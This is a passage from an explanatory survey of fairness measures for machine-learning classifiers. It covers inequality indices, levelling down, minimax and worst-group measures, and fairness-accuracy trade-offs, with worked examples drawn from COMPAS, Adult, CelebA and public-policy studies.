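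With this benefit function, the total depends only on how many false positives and false negatives there are, not on who they are. When a classifier makes equal numbers of the two mistakes, its total is exactly half its error rate. This is the case for C1, which misclassifies 40 percent of people, and C2, which misclassifies 60 percent. When benefits can only be 0 or 1, the total with an exponent of 2 is (1/μ − 1)/2, so for the equal-accuracy function it depends only on accuracy. Someone who thinks that every wrongful refusal is unfair may be content with such a total, but an evaluator who already knows the number of each kind of mistake learns something new only from the split.

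The between-group part also depends on group size, unlike a simple gap. In another of Speicher and colleagues' examples, 70 percent of the truly negative people are in one group and 30 percent in the other. One classifier has a false positive rate of 0.8 in the large group and 0.6 in the small one, and a second classifier reverses these rates. The gap is 20 points for both, but the between-group scores are 0.06 for the first and 0.04 for the second. The first classifier scores higher because it leaves more people badly off, which lowers the mean benefit that the index divides by.

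That ranking assumes that a false positive is bad for the person. If it is good for them, as when someone gets a loan they didn't qualify for, the evaluator would swap the 0 and the 1. The scores then become 0.008 and 0.010, which makes the second classifier more unfair. Equal false positive rates are the same condition under both codings, so an evaluator can't use that condition alone to choose between the rankings.

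### Methods that narrowed the gap and raised the total

Speicher and colleagues applied the split to two datasets. In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict which of 44,434 Americans earn more than $50,000 a year. The other dataset covers 5,786 criminal defendants and comes from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. Its task is to predict who will commit another crime within two years, and the positive label means low risk.

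For a logistic regression classifier on the COMPAS data, with groups formed by sex and race, the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01 as the researchers varied the threshold, while the total reached almost 0.6. The between-group share grew when they used more and smaller groups, for instance by adding age. Mathematically, subdividing groups can't lower the between-group part, and it equals the total once each person is a separate group.

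Three kinds of classifier, all trained for accuracy, had similar totals on the COMPAS data:

| | Accuracy | Total unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 66% | 0.145 |
| Support vector machine | 67% | 0.151 |
| Random forest | 65% | 0.134 |

For some groupings, such as by sex, the random forest had a much smaller between-group share than the other two classifiers, a difference that the total would not have shown.

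Group differences can be important even when their share of the total is small. In the loan example, the acceptance rates are 45 and 24 percent, yet the between-group part for equal acceptance rates is only 0.046 out of a total of 0.949, or 5 percent. Most of the total arises because the bank accepts some people and refuses others, which even a perfect classifier would do.

Most methods for making classifiers fairer try to reduce only the between-group part of unfairness. Speicher and colleagues proved that this can increase total unfairness. Among classifiers of a given accuracy, any classifier with a smaller between-group part than the one with the lowest total unfairness must have a larger within-group part, because its total can't be lower. They also proved that if the classifier with the smallest between-group part differs in that part from the one with the lowest total, its total is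 strictly higher.

To see whether this happens in practice, they used a method by Zafar and colleagues that reduces the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in the COMPAS data. It limits the covariance between a defendant's race and how far on the wrong side of the decision boundary the classifier places them. They tightened the limit in 20 steps, from no restriction to the strictest possible. As between-group unfairness fell, unfairness among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total unfairness rose as the limit went from 80 to 60 percent of its original value. This shows that the problem can occur with real data, but they tested only one method on one dataset, and total unfairness did not rise at every step.

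### Other lists of axioms

Axioms other than these five are also reasonable. *Fairness risk measures* (Williamson and Menon, 2019) starts from each group's average loss, such as its error rate, and combines the losses into a score equal to their mean plus a measure of how much they vary, so the score also reflects general performance. The paper lists seven axioms, adapted from the measurement of financial risk. Two resemble anonymity and zero at equality. They require that the score not depend on which group has which loss, and that it exceed the mean loss whenever the groups' losses differ. A third, convexity, prevents evaluators from lowering the score by dividing people into smaller groups. Two more concern units and limits.

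The remaining two of Williamson and Menon's axioms conflict with the entropy index. Under one of them, adding the same amount to every group's loss leaves unfairness unchanged. Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate for one group and 80 percent for another of equal size, and a second classifier is 70 and 60 percent accurate. They are equally unfair under this axiom, since the gap is 10 points for both. The between-group index is 0.0017 for the first and 0.0030 for the second, because it measures inequality relative to the mean. The axiom and the index disagree here in the same way that gaps and ratios do.

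The other is monotonicity, which says that the score can't get worse when every group does at least as well as before. The sum of mean loss and standard deviation violates it. If ten groups of equal size all have an error rate of 0.5, the sum is 0.50. If one group's error rate then falls to zero, the mean drops to 0.45 but the standard deviation rises to 0.15, so the sum rises to 0.60 even though nobody is worse off. (Williamson and Menon also reject this combination, but on the mistaken grounds that it isn't convex.) One solution is to replace the standard deviation with a term that counts only losses above the mean. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) uses a measure of this kind, which in its simplest form would fall from 0.50 to 0.495 in the ten-group example.

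Pure inequality indices don't satisfy monotonicity either. Heidari, Ferrari and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, consider this a serious flaw. They compare a model that gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8 with one that gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. The first model has an entropy index of zero and the second about 0.016, so the first counts as fairer. Yet four of the five people would gain from the second model, and the other would lose only 0.02.

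Heidari and colleagues propose measuring welfare instead, by raising each benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and taking the average. The result increases when anyone gains, and increases more when the gain goes to someone with little benefit. For models with the same mean benefit, it gives the same ranking as an inequality index. The two also agreed on five models for the COMPAS data, though the models' mean benefits ranged only from 0.89 to 0.97. However, welfare counts undeserved acceptance as a gain, so a classifier that accepts everybody has the highest welfare.

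The axioms can also apply to data before anyone trains a classifier. Vologdin, Tao and Gilad (2026), in *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy*, require three things of a measure of unfairness in a dataset. It must be zero if the data meet all the chosen fairness criteria and positive otherwise, adding criteria must never lower it, and it must remain accurate with random noise added to protect people's privacy. The other lists omit this last, practical requirement. The between-group part of the entropy index would fail the first requirement if the criterion were equal error rates, because it is zero for C2, whose error rates differ between groups.

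Mendez and Kampik (2026), in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*, define a fairness measure as any function that takes a record of who received what and returns a number from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning fair. This definition accommodates almost every measure, but it can't rule out bad ones. One measure they define, 1 minus the Theil index, doesn't always meet even the mild condition on the range. If one of six households has all the money, the Theil index is about 1.79, so the measure is about −0.79.

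Their example of child care subsidies in Australia shows that whether a division is equal depends on the unit of comparison. Dividing the national budget equally would give about 1,275 Australian dollars a month to each family or 896 to each child. Because families have different numbers of children, a division that is equal by one of these standards is unequal by the other.

### Are the benefit values arbitrary?

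Speicher and colleagues concede that a fairness notion determines only how outcomes rank, and that their exact values depend on the context. Those values can change which classifier scores as more unfair. The classifier that wrongly refuses 10 people and the one that wrongly accepts 20 both score 0.056 when undeserved acceptance is worth 2. Heidari and colleagues set it at 1.5 in their experiments, which would lower the second classifier's score to 0.017. A value of 3 would raise it to 0.163.

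But every measure of unfairness relies on such values, even if nobody states them. Comparing accuracy, for example, assumes that a wrongful refusal and a wrongful acceptance are equally bad. A benefit function makes the assumption explicit, so people can dispute it and try other values. Sometimes changing the values doesn't change the ranking. With undeserved acceptance at 1.5, C1 still does better than C2 (0.15 against 0.24). If plausible values give different rankings, the evaluator should report that the comparison depends on them.

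Benefits can also include things that error rates miss. Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, simulated a lender with two groups of applicants who qualified for loans equally often, but one group asked for $50,000 more on average. Adjusting the classifier to equalise error rates left a difference of $25,384 between the groups in average funding per applicant. When the researchers defined benefit as the amount lent, they could eliminate this difference while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. They designed the data to make this point, so the result doesn't show how often such differences arise. They argue that the right definition of benefit depends on how a prediction is used. A high estimate of someone's income, for instance, can help them when a bank uses it to assess credit but hurt them when a government uses it to set taxes.

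### Does an index hide who loses?

Anonymity means that the index does not change if two groups of equal size swap all their outcomes. A classifier that disadvantages a historically excluded group therefore gets the same score as one that disadvantages the other group in the same way. Williamson and Menon consider this clearly desirable because a fairness measure should not favour any group. But critics of a particular classifier usually want to know which group it harms, and the index does not show this.

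The split answers part of the objection. For C1, inequality within group 2 contributes 0.1375 of the total of 0.2, and inequality within group 3 only 0.0375. Most of the score therefore comes from the group with the highest mean benefit, because C1 wrongly accepts two of its members. The group means, 1.25 for group 2 and 0.75 for group 3, show that group 3 benefits least on average. The evaluator has to calculate these means anyway to find the between-group part, and can therefore publish them with the index without extra calculation.

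Group means can still miss a badly treated minority within a group. Smaller groups, such as women over 60 instead of all women, help to reveal it, but each mean is then calculated from fewer people. An evaluator who already knows which group needs protection can abandon anonymity and give that group more weight. Williamson and Menon suggest how to do this in their own framework, using the example of a weight of 0.9 for one group and 0.1 for the other.

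## The view that the worst-served group matters more than the gap

The second requirement is a figure for general performance, because a model can be what Balayn and colleagues call "totally fair and inaccurate". A lender that flipped a coin would on average accept half of the applicants who would repay and half of those who wouldn't, in both groups. The gaps in acceptance rate, true positive rate, false positive rate and accuracy would all be zero. The loan classifier is far more accurate, yet it has gaps in two of those four measures. Only the coin's precision would differ between groups, because it would match each group's base rate, 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Accepting everyone would also close the first three gaps, but accuracy would then be 50 percent in A and 20 percent in B. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that random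 and constant classifiers satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds perfectly.

A developer who has to close a gap can do so by making a good classifier worse for the group it serves best. This moves the classifier part of the way towards lending by coin flip, which nobody would do. Philosophers call this levelling down.

### The levelling-down argument

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can start by labelling more borderline Black patients as high-risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Once there are too many false alarms, the developer can still close any remaining gap by relabelling some white patients as low-risk.

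They give no figures for this, but suppose the program detects 90 percent of future cancers in white patients and 70 percent in Black patients, and the first step raises the rate for Black patients to 80 percent. Closing the rest of the gap means lowering the rate for white patients to 80 percent. The program then misses another 100 of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, and no Black patient is better off.

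Fairness methods can close a gap partly by lowering the higher rate, even if nobody intends this. They usually search for the most accurate classifier among those with a small gap. Changing the labels the classifier is least sure of reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain some of these. Raising only the lower rate would mean changing labels that are more likely to be right. Raising one rate and lowering the other therefore makes the rates meet with the least loss of accuracy.

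Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, on the Adult income data to equalise men's and women's acceptance rates, then their true positive rates, then their true negative rates. Each time, the lower rate rose and the higher one fell. The men's rate fell in the first two cases and the women's in the third.

This alone doesn't show that the losses were pointless, because the other group did gain. To find out, they compared three ways of changing a classifier that predicted a high income much less often for women than for men:

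| | Women's acceptance rate | Men's acceptance rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard equalising | Rises | Falls to meet it | Closed |
| Full levelling up | Rises to the men's original rate | Unchanged | Closed |
| Partial levelling up | Rises as far as under standard equalising | Unchanged | Smaller, but still there |

Women do equally well in the first and third rows, so they gained nothing from the men's loss in the first row. The third classifier is also more accurate than the first, but the first is fairer if judged by the gap. Full levelling up closes the gap without lowering the men's rate, but it reduces accuracy more than partial levelling up does.

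Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to strict egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters when something is shared out. Mittelstadt and colleagues repeat an extreme example. A lifeboat with three passengers will sink unless one goes overboard, and if only equality counts, it is better that all three drown. Few egalitarians accept this, because most also care how well off people are. Mittelstadt and colleagues complain that research on fair classifiers has adopted the strict version by default. Researchers measure gaps because they are easier to compute than welfare, and few connect their measure to any theory of justice. One exception they cite is a group of researchers who defended strict equality on the grounds that nobody could adequately justify an unequal distribution of prediction errors.

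### How often levelling down happens

The answer seems to depend on the kind of data. Zietlow and colleagues tested fairness methods on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels such as "eyeglasses", and compared accuracy for men and women. Every existing method they tried lowered average accuracy over 13 labels for both groups, including the one the classifier already served worse.

Their explanation is that a large neural network labels its training photographs almost perfectly, so there is hardly any gap in error rates to correct on those photographs. The gap appears on new photographs. A method that never checks its results on photographs kept out of training can easily narrow that gap by making the classifier worse in general.

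Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Without Leveling Down*, found more mixed results with text and images, using groups defined by up to four characteristics. In detecting smiles in CelebA, the FairGrad method raised the false positive rate from 8 to 14 percent in the best-served group and from 36 to 39 percent in the worst-served group. Yet a measure based on the ratio between groups improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. Another method, adversarial training, lowered the false positive rate in both groups. All four methods levelled down on some combination of dataset and metric, although the paper counts as levelling down any case in which either the best-served or the worst-served group did worse than under an ordinary classifier.

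Results look different for tables of personal records, the usual data in lending and criminal justice. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to 32 tasks, ran each of the 256 combinations 20 times, and counted the statistically significant changes. The privileged group is the one that usually gets the favourable label.

| | Fell | Rose | No clear change |
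|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate, privileged group | 52% | 7% | 41% |
| Acceptance rate, unprivileged group | 3% | 64% | 33% |
| True positive rate, privileged group | 51% | 7% | 42% |
| True positive rate, unprivileged group | 4% | 55% | 40% |

The unprivileged group rarely lost. Part of its gain is doubtful, because its false positive rate also rose in 61 percent of cases, and a loan that someone can't repay may harm them. Still, this is a transfer between groups, which Chen and colleagues call zero-sum.

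They then tested whether the privileged group had to lose. They applied MirrorFair, the method they considered best, only to the unprivileged group and kept the original decisions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everyone, this gave the privileged group a higher acceptance rate in 19 of the 32 tasks. The unprivileged group's rate was the same in 31 tasks and higher in one. Accuracy was the same in 28, higher in two and lower in two. So in those 19 tasks, applying the method to everyone had lowered the privileged group's acceptance rate without raising the unprivileged group's. But the gap in acceptance rates was significantly larger in 16 tasks and smaller in only one when the method was applied only to the unprivileged group, so an evaluator who looked at the gap would usually have picked the version that accepted fewer people.

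### Measures built on the worst-served group

Suppose a classifier is 90 percent accurate for one group and 70 percent for another of the same size, and a developer has two possible replacements:

| | Original | Levelled down | Rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the two groups | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.75 |
| Gap | 20 points | 0 | 10 points |
| Mean | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Worst group | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
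| Mean, counting the worse-served group twice | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The levelled-down classifier has the smallest gap but the lowest mean accuracy. The rebalanced classifier has the highest accuracy for the worst-served group, and the other two tie on that measure.

The last two rows correspond to theories of justice that *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) translates into fairness scores. The first is the philosopher John Rawls's max-min principle, which ranks arrangements by how well off the worst-off group is. The second is prioritarianism, which counts everybody's benefit but gives extra weight to the worse off. The same change can improve one score and lower the other. Moving from accuracies of 0.95 and 0.75 to 0.76 in both groups is an improvement by max-min, because the worse-served group gains one percentage point. A prioritarian score that gives that group double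 weight falls from 0.82 to 0.76, because the other group loses 19 points.

In machine learning, the max-min principle usually appears as minimax fairness, which minimises the largest error instead of maximising the smallest benefit. If r_g(h) is the average loss of classifier h in group g, the aim is to choose h so that the largest r_g(h) is as small as possible. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020) adds a condition called no unnecessary harm, which rules out a classifier if another available one is better for one group and at least as good for all the rest. This breaks the tie in the table, since the levelled-down classifier fails the condition whenever the original is available.

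They also prove that requiring equal error rates can't leave any group better off than the minimax classifier does. If a classifier has an error rate of 30 percent in every group, the minimax classifier has an error rate of at most 30 percent in every group, because it minimizes the highest group error rate.

Martinez and colleagues tried this on hospital notes, predicting which intensive-care patients would die. They formed eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient in fact died, including the outcome because an ordinary classifier did badly on the patients who died. "Equalised" in the table means they afterwards adjusted the predictions to bring the groups' accuracies closer together.

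| Accuracy, in percent | All patients | Mean of the eight groups | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.5 | 61.9 | 19.0 | 80.5 |
| An earlier fairness method, equalised | 62.8 | 58.3 | 51.5 | 17.8 |
| Minimax | 76.2 | 78.3 | 72.6 | 17.1 |
| Minimax, equalised | 72.4 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 11.4 |

The second and third classifiers have almost the same gap, but accuracy for the worst-served group differs by 21 points. Equalising the minimax classifier narrowed its gap by nearly 6 points and lowered accuracy over all patients by nearly 4. Accuracy for the worst-served group did not improve, and its small drop is well within the variation between runs.

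Mittelstadt and colleagues prefer a minimum rate constraint, which sets a level that every group must reach on a chosen rate, such as the share of cancers detected. Lowering a group's rate then never counts as progress, and is acceptable only if another group can't otherwise reach the minimum. When they gradually raised the minimum acceptance rate on the Adult data, the women's rate climbed until it met the men's, then both rose together. The gap closed without levelling down, though accuracy was typically lower than with a method that enforces equality directly.

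Philosophers call the underlying view sufficientarianism, which holds that what matters is that everyone has enough. The difficulty is deciding how much is enough. In the example of two groups, all three classifiers meet a threshold of 0.70, but only the rebalanced one meets 0.75. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard having to choose a threshold as an advantage, because it forces people to discuss how much harm is acceptable in the case at hand.

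All of these measures also depend on choosing a sensible rate. Zietlow and colleagues recommend the accuracy of the worst-served group and warn against using its true positive rate, which is highest when the classifier accepts everyone. In the loan example, accepting all 200 applicants gives both groups a true positive rate of 100%, but 130 of the loans default.

### Why a gap can still matter

In the cancer example, an accurate result for one patient takes nothing away from another. But with jobs, university places and loans from a fixed budget, one group's advantage leaves less for everyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down can be justified in such cases, and give the example of American colleges that spend far more on men's sport than on women's and couldn't afford to spend that much on both. Chen and colleagues avoided such limits by accepting more people. The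 overall acceptance rate rose by 3.3 points when they applied MirrorFair only to the unprivileged group, and by 2.3 points when they applied it to everyone. A lender that couldn't fund the extra loans would have to turn other applicants away.

Some egalitarians also object to inequality because of what it does to people's standing. Suppose a bank approves 99 percent of creditworthy applicants in one group and 70 percent in another. It meets a minimum of 70 percent, and a measure based only on the worst-served group's rate would score it the same as a bank that approves 70 percent in both groups. People in the second group can still complain that the bank treats them as less important. They can also point to the 99 percent as evidence that the bank could do better for them, although it may have better information about the first group.

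Discrimination law makes the same kind of comparison, since a claimant has to show that they were treated worse than somebody else. According to Wilms and Heitz, one question in a discrimination case is whether the decision-maker could have achieved its goal with less inequality. A court can't answer that question from the worst group's rate or from a threshold.

Comparing groups can lead courts to accept levelling down too. In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court let the city of Jackson, Mississippi, close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), it reasoned that withdrawing a benefit from women could remedy unequal treatment just as extending it to men could. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that European Union law is less clear on the point. They also argue that such remedies can express contempt for one group even when they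 treat everyone the same on paper. Jackson's closures left Black residents without pools and showed that the city would rather have none than share them.

But levelling down has sometimes served equality. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and gay and lesbian residents took this as support. A developer could hold back a classifier's performance for the group it serves best until it works acceptably for the others. That decision would be deliberate and temporary, and people could dispute the reason for it, unlike when a fairness method lowers performance without anyone noticing.

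None of this requires choosing classifiers by their gap. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gaps a useful warning that a classifier may be harming some group, but object to using them to decide which classifier to deploy.

### Whether a gap and a mean are enough together

Balayn and colleagues report the spread and the mean of the groups' performance side by side. Readers can then see that the coin flip, which scores a perfect 0 for unfairness, scores only 0.5 for performance. With two groups, they can also calculate the worst group's performance by subtracting half the gap from the mean. For the original classifier above, that is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70.

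With three groups this no longer works. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.8, a gap of 30 points and a spread of 0.14. Accuracies of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.7 have the same mean, gap and spread, but their lowest accuracy is ten points higher. With many groups, levelling down also barely changes the mean. For example, if accuracy in the best-served of 16 groups falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the mean drops by little more than one point.

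Two figures also don't say how much performance is worth giving up for a smaller gap. Maheshwari and colleagues leave this to the user, in a single score that combines the gap with the level of the worst-served group. If w is the worst group's rate, b the best group's and α a weight between 0 and 1, unfairness is

α(1 − w) + (1 − α)(b − w)/(1 − w)

(The paper prints the last fraction as (1 − b)/(1 − w), which shrinks as the gap grows, and its published scores for CelebA fit that version. The formula here is the one that fits its worked example.)

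In the example, one classifier has true positive rates of 0.50 and 0.60 for the two groups, and another has 0.65 and 0.95. The first is worse for both groups but has the smaller gap, and it counts as fairer unless α is above 0.81. The paper recommends setting α to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, depending on the application, and the first classifier counts as fairer at all three values. No value of α penalises a change from rates of 0.90 and 0.70 to 0.70 in both groups, because the worst group's rate is unchanged and the gap disappears.

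In practice, reporting both figures has not prevented levelling down. Zietlow and colleagues found that most papers on fairness methods already gave accuracy together with a gap, and accepted a small loss in one for an improvement in the other. Two results on CelebA show why that can mislead. With FairGrad, general performance fell from 81 to 77 percent, the measure of inequality improved slightly, and the worst-served group had more false positives than before. Zietlow and colleagues' own method adds synthetic photographs of whichever group the classifier currently serves worst. With four groups, formed by sex and true label, overall accuracy fell from 87.4 to 85.8 percent and the gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 22 to 12 points, but accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7 to 68.1 percent. The two summary figures moved in the same directions in both cases.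 Only the figures for each group, before and after the change, show that Zietlow and colleagues' method helped the worst-served group and FairGrad hurt it.

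## Whether fairness costs accuracy

Many researchers assume that making a classifier fairer makes it less accurate. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, found that researchers commonly call this trade-off "inherent" or "unavoidable", mostly because the experiments they ran or cited had shown one. The assumption combines three claims. The first, which is mathematical, is that the best possible classifier becomes less accurate when it must meet a fairness condition. The second is that the classifiers banks, hospitals and governments actually use would become less accurate if made fairer. The third, which is about measurement, is that the accuracy an evaluator calculates is worth keeping.

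### What a perfect classifier would lose

In the loan example, a perfect classifier accepts 50 of the 100 applicants in A and 20 of the 100 in B. To accept equal shares of both groups, the lender must refuse 30 people in A who would repay, lend to 30 people in B who would default, or do some of each. Each option adds 30 mistakes among 200 applicants, so accuracy falls by 15 percentage points.

When the groups differ in size, it is cheaper to make the mistakes in the smaller one, because one percentage point of a small group is fewer people. If A makes up a share q of all applicants and the acceptance gap falls from d₀ to d, the smallest possible loss of accuracy is

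loss = min(q, 1 − q) × (d₀ − d)

Žliobaitė (2015), in *On the relation between accuracy and fairness in binary classification*, gives this formula and credits it to earlier work by Kamiran and colleagues. In the example, the loss is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 percentage points. If B were a tenth of the applicants, the loss would be 3 points, all of it from bad loans in B. If A were a tenth of the applicants instead, the loss would again be 3 points, but the lender would be refusing good applicants in A, which is levelling down.

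A lender with a fixed number of loans doesn't have this choice, since it must refuse one person in A for each extra person it accepts in B. Its loss is 2q(1 − q) × (d₀ − d). This is still 15 points when the groups are equal in size, but 5.4 points instead of 3 when one group is a tenth of the total.

A perfect classifier already has equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal precision across groups, so requiring them does not reduce its accuracy. Any conflict between these conditions and accuracy arises because real classifiers are imperfect.

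### The best classifier that the data allow

Two loan applicants with identical files can differ in whether they repay, so even the most accurate rule based on those files makes some errors. That rule accepts everyone whose probability of repaying, given their file, is above 1/2.

A fairness condition moves this threshold in opposite directions for the two groups. Accepting someone with probability s instead of refusing them changes the expected number of mistakes by 1 − 2s. It also widens the acceptance gap if the person is in A and narrows it if they are in B, and by more when the group is small. Let λ be the number of points of accuracy that the lender will give up to narrow the gap by one point. The best thresholds for narrowing the acceptance gap are then

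- in A: 1/2 + λ / 2q
- in B: 1/2 − λ / 2(1 − q)

Accepting someone changes a group's true positive rate only if they are truly positive, so the effect on the gap is proportional to s. If t_A is the share of all applicants who are in A and truly positive, and t_B is the same share for B, the thresholds become 1/(2 − λ/t_A) for A and 1/(2 + λ/t_B) for B. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses both pairs of formulas.

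With equal groups and λ at 0.1, the thresholds for the acceptance gap are 0.6 and 0.4. If B is a tenth of the applicants and λ is 0.05, the thresholds are 0.53 and 0.25, so the smaller group's threshold moves nine times as far from 0.5 as the larger group's.

The formulas also show how the loss of accuracy grows as the gap closes. Refusing an applicant with a 51 percent chance of repaying hardly affects accuracy, because refusal is right 49 percent of the time. Refusing one with a 60 percent chance means 0.2 fewer correct decisions on average. Closing the first few points of the gap therefore hardly lowers accuracy, and each further point lowers it more. A perfect classifier has no borderline applicants, so with groups of equal size it loses half a point of accuracy for every point of the gap it closes, including the first. Better predictions can thus increase the accuracy lost by equalizing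 acceptance rates, even as they reduce the accuracy lost by equalizing true positive rates.

### The Pareto frontier

The Pareto frontier is the set of classifiers for which neither fairness nor accuracy can be improved without worsening the other. Wilms and Heitz proved that when the fairness score depends only on each group's average benefit, every classifier on the frontier applies a threshold to the probability of being truly positive, with a separate threshold for each group.

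The proof works by exchange. Suppose a lender accepts some members of a group and refuses others who are more likely to repay. In the ordinary case, the lender can replace some of the accepted members with some of the refused ones, in proportions that leave the group's average benefit unchanged, and earn more. The original rule was therefore not on the frontier. This holds whether the developer changed the training data, the training method or the finished classifier's decisions.

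Sometimes, though, the best rule accepts people below the threshold instead of above it. Wilms and Heitz consider a treatment that saves sick patients but has severe side effects for healthy ones. The benefit is 1 for a treated sick patient, −1 for a treated healthy patient, and 0 for anyone untreated. The provider gains 1 from treating a sick patient and loses 0.5 from treating a healthy one. In a simulated population, once the gap in average benefit had to be below 0.18, the frontier rules treated the members of one group who were less likely to be sick and left out those who were more likely. Such a rule is indefensible, but it is on the frontier because it narrows the gap by lowering that group's average benefit, and the provider loses less than it would with an ordinary threshold.

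To locate the frontier, Wilms and Heitz tried 1,000 thresholds for each group, each as a minimum and as a maximum, which makes 4 million combinations. They kept the ones that no other combination beat. The calculation needs only the distribution of probabilities in each group, which is easier to estimate than an accurate probability for every individual.

They then compared an existing method, PF-SMG, with threshold rules on the Adult income data. They trained a logistic regression on 5,000 people and tested 10,000 pairs of thresholds on another 40,222. The threshold rules were more accurate at every level of fairness. PF-SMG had no access to people's group, but this does not fully explain its lower accuracy, because it did worse even at the most accurate point, where the best threshold is the same for both groups. It had learned a blurred threshold, accepting some people just below it and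 refusing some just above. When it had to narrow the gap in acceptance rates between the groups, it also learned in effect to use a different threshold for each group, presumably by inferring the group from other information. This is awkward for the law, since openly using different thresholds may be illegal and a classifier can arrive at them without being told anyone's group.

Their theorem covers one fairness score at a time. It doesn't apply to equalized odds, which requires two rates to be equal.

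Sharma and colleagues estimate the frontier without a classifier, using only each individual's group and soft label. A soft label is the probability that a case is positive, such as 0.8 if 80 percent of annotators called it positive. The best possible classifier errs on a case with probability c or 1 − c, whichever is smaller, where c is the soft label. For three cases with soft labels of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the lowest possible average error is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.2)/3, or about 23 percent. To add fairness, they use half the data to estimate the thresholds for a given λ and the other half to estimate the error rate and the gap. They vary λ to trace the frontier.

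They tested this on simulated data with known probabilities, on a set of photographs that many people had labelled, and on the Adult data. Averaged over five runs, their curve showed fewer errors at each level of unfairness than three existing methods. A fourth method, MIFPO, often gave an even lower curve, but it calculates a different bound, which varied a lot between runs and may be impossible for any classifier to reach. Some of the existing methods made more errors than necessary even with no fairness requirement, so attributing all of their errors to fairness would overstate how much it reduces accuracy.

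For the Adult data, the soft labels came from a logistic regression, so the estimated limit is only as accurate as that model's probabilities. Small groups also make estimation harder. In the main term of Sharma and colleagues' guarantee for equal acceptance, halving a group's share of the data while keeping λ fixed multiplies the number of cases needed to estimate its threshold by 16. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, also find that limited data affect the groups unequally, and work out how many people to sample from each.

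Developers may want to move along the frontier after training, for example when a regulator tightens its rules. Changing a finished classifier's thresholds is quick, but often loses more accuracy than training a new one with the fairness requirement built in. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) found that a classifier regains the most accuracy from a larger permitted acceptance gap when many cases lie close to the thresholds that strict equality requires. Those cases are the first to return to their most likely label as the gap grows. Sakata and Fukuchi trained a model to place many cases near those thresholds. On real datasets, adjusting its thresholds did about as well as retraining for each new requirement, and sometimes better.

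### Classifiers in use

A classifier that is not on the frontier between accuracy and fairness can become fairer without losing accuracy, or improve on both. A classifier on the frontier must lose some accuracy to become fairer, but the loss may be too small to matter if only borderline decisions have to change.

*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) tested whether fairness reduces accuracy in four settings where a programme could help only a limited number of people. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San José, California, had too few inspectors to check all its apartment buildings each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out. The fourth setting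 was hypothetical but used real data from DonorsChoose, a website where American teachers raise money for classroom projects.

The researchers measured accuracy as precision among those selected, and fairness as the ratio between groups' true positive rates. Before any correction, the true positive rate in the Kansas programme was about 50 percent higher for white people than for everyone else, and the disparity in El Salvador reached 250 percent. The researchers set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the true positive rates while keeping the number of people selected the same. They chose the thresholds on past data and tested them on later data.

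The disparities shrank substantially in all four settings, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point, which is five people on the Kansas list of 500. The p-values for the changes in precision ranged from 0.47 to 0.84, so chance alone would often produce changes that large.

The loss of accuracy can be small because the people swapped on and off the list have similar scores. Suppose everyone on a list of 500 has a score above 0.50. Equal true positive rates require thresholds of 0.55 for one group and 0.45 for the other, so the programme drops people with an average score of about 0.525 and adds people with an average of about 0.475. Each swap loses an average of 0.05 correct selections, so 50 swaps lose 2.5, or half a percentage point of precision.

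Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that short lists helped keep the loss of accuracy small. Near a high threshold, many people on either side are truly positive, so a small shift in the threshold changes the true positive rate a lot. They expect larger losses where a programme can reach more people, or where the model predicts much less well for one group. The method also worked less well for small groups when they chose a separate model for each group. Hispanic people made up 11 percent of the Kansas data, and the model that looked best for them often did worse on later data.

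The loss in accuracy is sometimes large. In the intensive-care study described above, Martinez and colleagues lowered accuracy over all patients by 13 points to improve accuracy for the worst-served group.

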